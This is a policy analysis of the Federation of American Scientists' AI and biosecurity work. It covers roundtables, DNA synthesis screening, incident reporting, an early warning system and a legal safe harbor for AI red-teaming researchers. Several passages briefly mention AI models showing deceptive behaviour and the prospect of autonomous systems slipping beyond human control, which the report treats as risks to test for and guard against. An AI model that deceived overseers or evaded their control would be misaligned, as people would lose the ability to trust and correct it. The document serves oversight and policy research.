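FAS returned to the subject in its 18-month project with the Future of Life Institute. The project included six roundtables, six briefings for policymakers and one for the press, according to FAS's final report, *Converging Risks* (2026). One roundtable each covered biology, nuclear weapons, cyber security, military AI and artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of work), and the sixth covered how the risks interact.

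More than 300 people took part in the workshops. Those who agreed to be named came mostly from think tanks, universities and advocacy groups, with a few from government. FAS says frontier AI companies also took part, but none of their employees are among the named participants. The closest is Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' joint safety body.

More than 50 experts attended the biology roundtable in Washington on 12 June 2025. They included staff from the offices of Senator Chuck Schumer and Representative Chrissy Houlahan, both Democrats, and officials from the biotechnology commission. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes the discussion and reprints three background papers.

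Participants thought language models could increase the danger by giving more people access to biological knowledge, and design tools could increase it by extending what skilled people can do. They also thought testing was falling badly behind. One participant pointed out that research influencing policy in 2025 had been published in 2024 and used AI models created in 2022. Biology makes the problem worse because a good answer from a model doesn't show that someone could carry out the laboratory work, which depends heavily on practical skill and experience.

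Despite the uncertainty, many participants thought that useful action was possible straight away. They favoured several layers of defence: safeguards in AI models, screening by suppliers, monitoring, and preparation for an outbreak. FAS drew up five policy options from the discussion, which the participants did not necessarily endorse:

- a rapid programme to test how much AI helps with biological tasks
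- long-term funding for research on the risk
- stronger DNA synthesis screening
- tiered access to AI models with biological capabilities
- better coordination among federal agencies

Hamza Chaudhry, who leads the Future of Life Institute's work on AI and national security, wrote one of the background papers. It is fairly restrained, even though the institute had earlier called for a pause in AI development. Chaudhry wrote that AI gave would-be attackers marginal help at the time, and he warned against both complacency and exaggeration. Stephenson's paper adds that very few people understand both AI and biology well enough to design the safeguards.

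The project's other papers include FAS's *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), based on a July 2025 roundtable. *Converging Risks* brings the subjects together by treating risk as a product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. It also compares three views of AI's future: that AI is overhyped, that it is powerful but manageable, and that it could lead to autonomous systems beyond human control. The paper looks for policies that would make sense under more than one of these views.

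They recommended building up the government's technical expertise first, and then working in five areas:

- **Testing:** Agencies would measure dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour, and track how far AI was automating AI research itself.
- **Controls on models:** Developers would protect model weights from theft and publish safety plans.
- **Use in high-risk settings:** Military, nuclear-related and biological uses would need independent review. The people in charge would need enough time, information and authority to overrule an AI system.
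- **Defence:** Trusted defenders would get early access to powerful cyber tools, and better DNA screening would arrive before AI made harmful biological work much easier.
- **Resilience:** Governments would prepare for cyberattacks, pandemics and other crises that prevention had failed to stop.

The report adopts the earlier proposals for CAISI+ and a federally funded research centre in its recommendations on testing. Most of its other recommendations are much less specific than the 2023 memos. An official could have put Moulange and Rose's programme into a budget request, but would still have to decide nearly everything about how to "build resilience".

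FAS launched the report on 20 May 2026 at a gala in Washington's International Spy Museum. FAS says more than 200 leaders attended. It gave awards to Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, according to its announcement (2026). The attendance and awards show that FAS could attract influential people from both parties, but not that any of them adopted its recommendations.

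### After the 2023 AI executive order

Most of the 2023 memos tied their proposals to specific sections of Biden's order. This was reasonable while agencies had deadlines to meet, but it left the proposals vulnerable when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Synthesis screening has fared best since then, perhaps because it had wide support outside FAS and did not depend on one administration's approach to AI.

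The government had issued voluntary screening guidance since 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's order went further, and in April 2024 OSTP required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed its screening framework. FAS's memos came after the order, so they can't have been the source of this requirement, although Rath's proposals might have improved it.

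On 5 May 2025, Trump signed an order on the safety and security of biological research that gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework. It also called for legislative proposals within 180 days to cover research without federal funding, as ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) notes. The AI Action Plan endorsed screening that July, but the new framework did not appear on time. In June 2026, Senator Jon Ossoff (2026) wrote to OSTP asking whether the new framework existed.

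The White House published a national screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified suppliers, which must check both customers and sequences. NIST will write the standards and tests. Certification makes this policy stronger than one that relies on suppliers' own assurances.

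The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, but NIST has not received enough money for its new duties, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get the funding. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who had contributed to the FAS project, pointed out that the policy does not cover the many synthesis machines already in use.

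The rules also don't cover buyers without federal funding, whom FAS and its partners had wanted to include in 2024. Covering them would require a law. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it.

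Biological design tools remain largely outside federal rules. A July 2026 policy on high-risk research covers work that would turn certain computer-generated designs into dangerous biological agents. It does not prohibit purely computational research, including building the tools, unless the work involves a country or other entity of concern. The November policy imposes duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on AI model developers. The Congressional Research Service also describes automated laboratories, but mentions no federal requirement for them to screen customers as Alexanian proposed.

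As part of its work on DNA screening, NIST is studying how to reduce the risks from design tools. This study partly overlaps with Rath's proposal. There is less sign of the dedicated testing programme that Moulange and Rose wanted, and in January 2026 FAS was still asking for a rapid way to test AI's biological capabilities.

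## Legislation, government staffing and the change of agenda after January 2025

Testing an AI model does little good unless the results reach someone who can act on them. Three memos from FAS's 2024 sprint on AI legislation asked Congress to improve the flow of information:

| Proposal | Who reports | What they report | To whom | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting hub | Companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public | Harm that an AI system has caused or could plausibly cause | NIST | No |
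| Early warning system | Developers of the most advanced models, and anyone else who finds a danger | Dangerous capabilities | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which alerts other agencies | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Researcher protection | Independent researchers | Unsafe behaviour by AI models | The Defense Department, for models it uses; otherwise left open | No |

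### Incident reporting

FAS had already asked for an incident database in its July 2023 comment to the White House. It wanted the Department of Homeland Security to collect voluntary reports of AI breaches, failures and misuse, and share anonymised or combined data with developers, researchers and policymakers. FAS thought the department could do this under its existing powers. NIST would have helped design and maintain the database, according to Virtualization Review (2023), and one model was the federal database of aviation accidents.

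In their 2024 memo *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues proposed that NIST run the whole reporting system for AI incidents. They argued that the existing databases, run by the OECD and a nonprofit, rely mainly on press reports and probably miss most incidents. They modeled their proposal on aviation, where NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration. NIST could be a similar neutral party because it sets standards but doesn't punish companies.

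People who filed reports could keep their identity from everyone except the hub's staff. The forms would have room for a lot of detail, nearly all of it optional. Companies that let the hub share a redacted version of their reports could see other companies' reports sooner or in more detail. The memo also called for legal protection for employees who report their employers, and put the cost at $10 million to $25 million a year.

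Under a voluntary system, companies have the least reason to report their most embarrassing failures. According to the memo, reporting would earn them public trust and goodwill from enforcement agencies. But the proposal would also let the hub pass incidents to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, with only a general promise to limit retribution. Companies would probably want a legal guarantee that the government couldn't use a voluntary report against them.

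All four authors came from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group (Robusto, 2024, *ARI Participates in Federation of American Scientists' AI Legislation Policy Sprint*). ARI promoted the hub again in its own *Policy Recommendations*. Representative Nathaniel Moran has since introduced a bill on reporting high-risk AI incidents to the federal government, according to PYMNTS. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* describes a separate proposal for Defense Department staff and contractors, and reports that NIST is considering guidelines on AI incidents under the AI Action Plan.

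### The early warning system

An incident hub would learn mostly from things that had already gone wrong. FAS's *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* proposed a way to alert the government earlier, when someone discovers that a model could do serious harm. Staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote the paper, according to IAPS's *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*.

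In the memo's example, a company finds during development that its model can discover and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. The company reports this to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The bureau passes the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which confirms the finding. CISA then arranges for the developer and infrastructure operators to use the model to find and fix weak points.

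Other agencies would lead on other dangers. The Energy Department, for example, would lead on nuclear weapons. The AI Safety Institute would take any report that did not clearly belong to another agency. If a threat could kill hundreds or thousands of people, the President and the National Security Council would take charge.

Reporting would be compulsory for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The proposal predicted that most early reports would come from five to ten companies, and estimated that the bureau would need $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That would cover sorting the reports and checking compliance, but the agencies verifying and responding to the threats would also need money.

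The authors chose the bureau partly because it already received similar reports under Biden's 2023 AI executive order. They warned that the next administration might overturn that requirement, so they wanted Congress to put it into law. Congress had not done so when President Trump revoked the order.

Trump's June 2026 order revives a small part of the idea by providing for voluntary early access to models. According to FAS, it also sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The 2024 memo would also have covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems.

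The hub and the early warning system overlap more than either memo indicates. Both would take reports of dangerous capabilities, so a developer could have to deal with two Commerce Department offices about the same finding. If Congress wanted both, a single place for developers to send reports would be simpler.

### Protection for independent researchers

Outside researchers could report to either system, but they first need to be able to test the models. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibit much of this testing. Researchers who break the terms risk losing their accounts or facing legal action, including under a federal anti-hacking law and the copyright law on breaking digital locks. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection.

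The memo made two main proposals. Congress had already ordered the Defense Department to create a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws in the AI models the department uses. The memo proposed extending the programme to "unsafe model behaviors" and included the legislative text. It also proposed that Congress protect good-faith research on generative AI by widening a safe harbor in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill about social media. Companies would also have to share more data with researchers.

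The bug bounty was the easier request because it needed only a few lines in the defence bill that Congress passes every year, but it would help only with models the military uses. The safe harbor would do much more for researchers, but it depended on a bill that had not passed.

More testing could expose methods of misuse, and a researcher who publishes a working method before the company has fixed the problem may help people who could never have found it. The memo went too far in claiming that testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries would find the flaws anyway. The safe harbor would cover only research that followed strict good-faith rules. Those rules could require researchers to tell the company first, but the memo didn't spell them out.

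Researchers later made some progress at the Copyright Office, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* found that good-faith AI research still lacked a clear legal safe harbor.

### The other memos and the House bills

The sprint's education memos included a proposal for faster trials of AI teaching tools, on the grounds that a tool could change several times before a conventional study finished. The sprint also included two memos on AI in healthcare.

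FAS also endorsed bills in its own name. In September 2024, the House Science Committee approved three that FAS supported. FAS's press release (2024) gives the number H.R. 9403 to two of them and mixes up some of the sponsors. The correct numbers appear in the House Science Committee's *Science Committee Passes Nine Bills to Support the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence*:

- **H.R. 9197, the Small Business Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act,** would have NIST write guidance on AI for small businesses. The House passed a new version on 23 February 2026, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Chairman Babin, Ranking Member Lofgren Applaud House Passage of Bipartisan SST Committee* (2026).
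- **H.R. 9402, the NSF AI Education Act,** would have the National Science Foundation (NSF) fund AI scholarships and training for teachers. Rep. Vince Fong (2024) introduced it with Andrea Salinas. The committee unanimously approved a new version in June 2026, according to Fong's *Fong AI Education Bill Passes Committee* (2026).
- **H.R. 9403, the Expanding AI Voices Act,** would write into law an NSF programme that helps historically Black colleges, tribal colleges and other minority-serving institutions take part in AI research. Valerie Foushee and Frank Lucas led it, as Foushee's *Ranking Member Foushee and Chairman Lucas Pass Bill to Increase Diversity* (2024) confirms. The original went no further than the committee, according to Open States (2024). Its supporters reintroduced it in January 2026 as H.R. 7158, as The Lobby's *Expanding AI Voices Act* (2026) records.

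None of the three became law in 2024. They were fairly uncontroversial bills that would spread AI skills and put no restrictions on developers.

### Visas and government staff

In its 2023 comment, FAS also considered how to keep foreign AI researchers in the United States. Some researchers on J-1 exchange visas must go home for two years before they can apply for permanent residence. A federal agency can request a waiver for someone whose work it values. FAS wanted OSTP, the White House science office, to help agencies adopt a clear process like the Defense Department's, which has a dedicated web page, a checklist and a sample letter. This improvement would have taken little effort because agencies could already request waivers.

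The early warning memo recommended flexible pay and direct hire authority, which lets agencies skip parts of the usual competition for federal jobs. Langevin, who works on AI policy at FAS, argued in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) that agencies need product managers, procurement specialists and privacy experts as well as machine learning specialists. Some agencies' chief AI officers have technical expertise and their own staff, but others do the job alongside unrelated duties. A small agency that supervises offenders was still working out its procedures for high-impact AI, while Homeland Security already had a review system.

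### The letter on AI inventories

Agencies must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, which let the public see some of what they do with the technology. On 6 March 2025, FAS and 16 other organisations, including Mozilla, Public Citizen and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked the White House to keep the inventories at their existing level of detail. The letter went to OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells agencies what to report.

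FAS (2025) appealed to Trump's own record. He had created the inventories by executive order at the end of his first term, and Congress later required them by law. The Biden administration added much more detail, including information on risks. FAS pointed out that Homeland Security had reported 158 active uses of AI, 29 of them high-risk, and had documented how it was reducing the risks for 24. Without that detail, nobody outside the department would know that the other five lacked this documentation.

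The new administration kept the inventories but asked fewer questions. FedScoop's *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting* compared the June 2025 guidance with Biden's. Agencies still had to give a system's stage of development, whether they had bought or built it, and whether it used personal information. For high-impact uses, they also had to report on testing and independent review. But they no longer had to disclose:

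- whether people received reasonable notice that they were dealing with AI
- whether people could opt out
- whether the system could act without human intervention
- whether it performed much worse for some demographic groups

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), a later version, also lets agencies report in bulk on 20 common uses, such as drafting documents and writing code. High-impact uses still need their own entries, and agencies can't withhold a use to avoid embarrassment. The 2025 inventories listed about 3,600 uses, nearly 70 per cent more than the year before, according to FedScoop.

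The inventories continued, as FAS and its partners had asked, but without some of the questions that mattered most to people affected by AI decisions. The letter probably made little difference to the inventories' survival. The law already required them, and Lynne Parker, who had played a major role in creating them, was back at the White House as OSTP's principal deputy director. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* found that OMB had also kept much of Biden's wider system for overseeing agencies' AI.

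### The 2025 fellowship memos

Besides the CAISI+ and defence benchmarking proposals, the 2025 AI safety fellowship produced four memos, which Stephenson and colleagues summarise:

- **Interpretability:** This is research into how AI models work internally. The memo argued that unreliable AI could discourage people from using it, especially where the stakes are high, and so weaken American leadership.
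- **Assurance and security:** The government would coordinate research on ways to check that AI systems are safe and work as intended. One aim was to secure the worldwide adoption of American AI.
- **Nuclear command systems:** The government would develop a framework for assessing the risks of adding AI. Better detection of threats could strengthen deterrence, but people might trust the AI too readily, the AI could invent information, and attackers could exploit its software. It could also undermine a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.
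- **State and local government:** Congress would create a grant programme, coordinated by CISA, to help states and local governments deal with AI.

The interpretability and assurance memos present safety research as a way to get more people to use American AI. This argument was probably more likely to persuade the new administration than a warning about catastrophe. But if people adopt AI quickly without understanding how it works, adoption gives the government little reason to fund the research.

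### How much the agenda changed

FAS's arguments changed more than its proposals. In 2023, it wanted compulsory risk assessments for every frontier model. In September 2024, Correa praised the House bills partly because they would spread AI's benefits "more equitably across our economy". By mid-2025, FAS's authors were writing about American leadership, exports and security, and mostly asking for research, grants and government testing rather than new duties for developers. FAS had also been friendly towards Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee to run OSTP, saying his record was an encouraging sign that they could work together constructively.

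It is hard to attribute all of this to the new administration, because the fellows applied before Trump took office and had probably chosen their subjects before they knew his policies. They wrote the memos later, though, and could have adjusted the arguments. Two of the six, Joe O'Brien and Jam Kraprayoon, had also co-written the 2024 early warning memo.

The language of competition was not new either. The researcher protection memo had warned in June 2024 that AI could give China and Russia a strategic advantage. Different people wrote the memos, which may explain some of the apparent change.

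FAS also continued to raise its older concerns. In a 2026 article, Langevin criticised the loss of rules that had required agencies to look for discrimination, notify people and let them opt out. She worried that a planned Medicare trial of AI in approving treatments could wrongly delay or deny care. In September 2026, an FAS blog post on "soft law" argued against relying indefinitely on voluntary commitments with no enforceable accountability.

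FAS hardly changed its request for more testing capacity at the Commerce Department between 2024, when it campaigned for NIST's AI budget, and 2025, when it published the CAISI+ proposal. The main change was in how FAS and its authors justified such work, as one would expect from an organisation trying to persuade whoever is in office.

### Dean Ball's memo and the AI Action Plan

Ball, an FAS author who later worked on the AI Action Plan, proposed in *Accelerating Materials Science with AI and Robotics* (November 2024) that the Energy Department build one or two pilot "self-driving labs". AI models would suggest new materials, robots would make and test them, and the results would improve the models. The labs would cost $20 million to $40 million, and the total, including data and AI models, would be $130 million to $240 million.

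The AI Action Plan recommends federal investment in automated laboratories, including for materials science. The recommendation also covers several other fields and gives the work to several agencies, so it is not a close copy of Ball's proposal.

The idea of self-driving labs also predated Ball's memo. *Automating Scientific Discovery* (Yang, 2024), another FAS memo, had argued for them ten months earlier, and the Energy Department's national laboratories had already invested in small ones. Ball returned to the subject in March 2025 in *The Future of Materials Science*, for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University. FAS may have helped him develop the proposal, but he would probably have taken the idea to the White House anyway.
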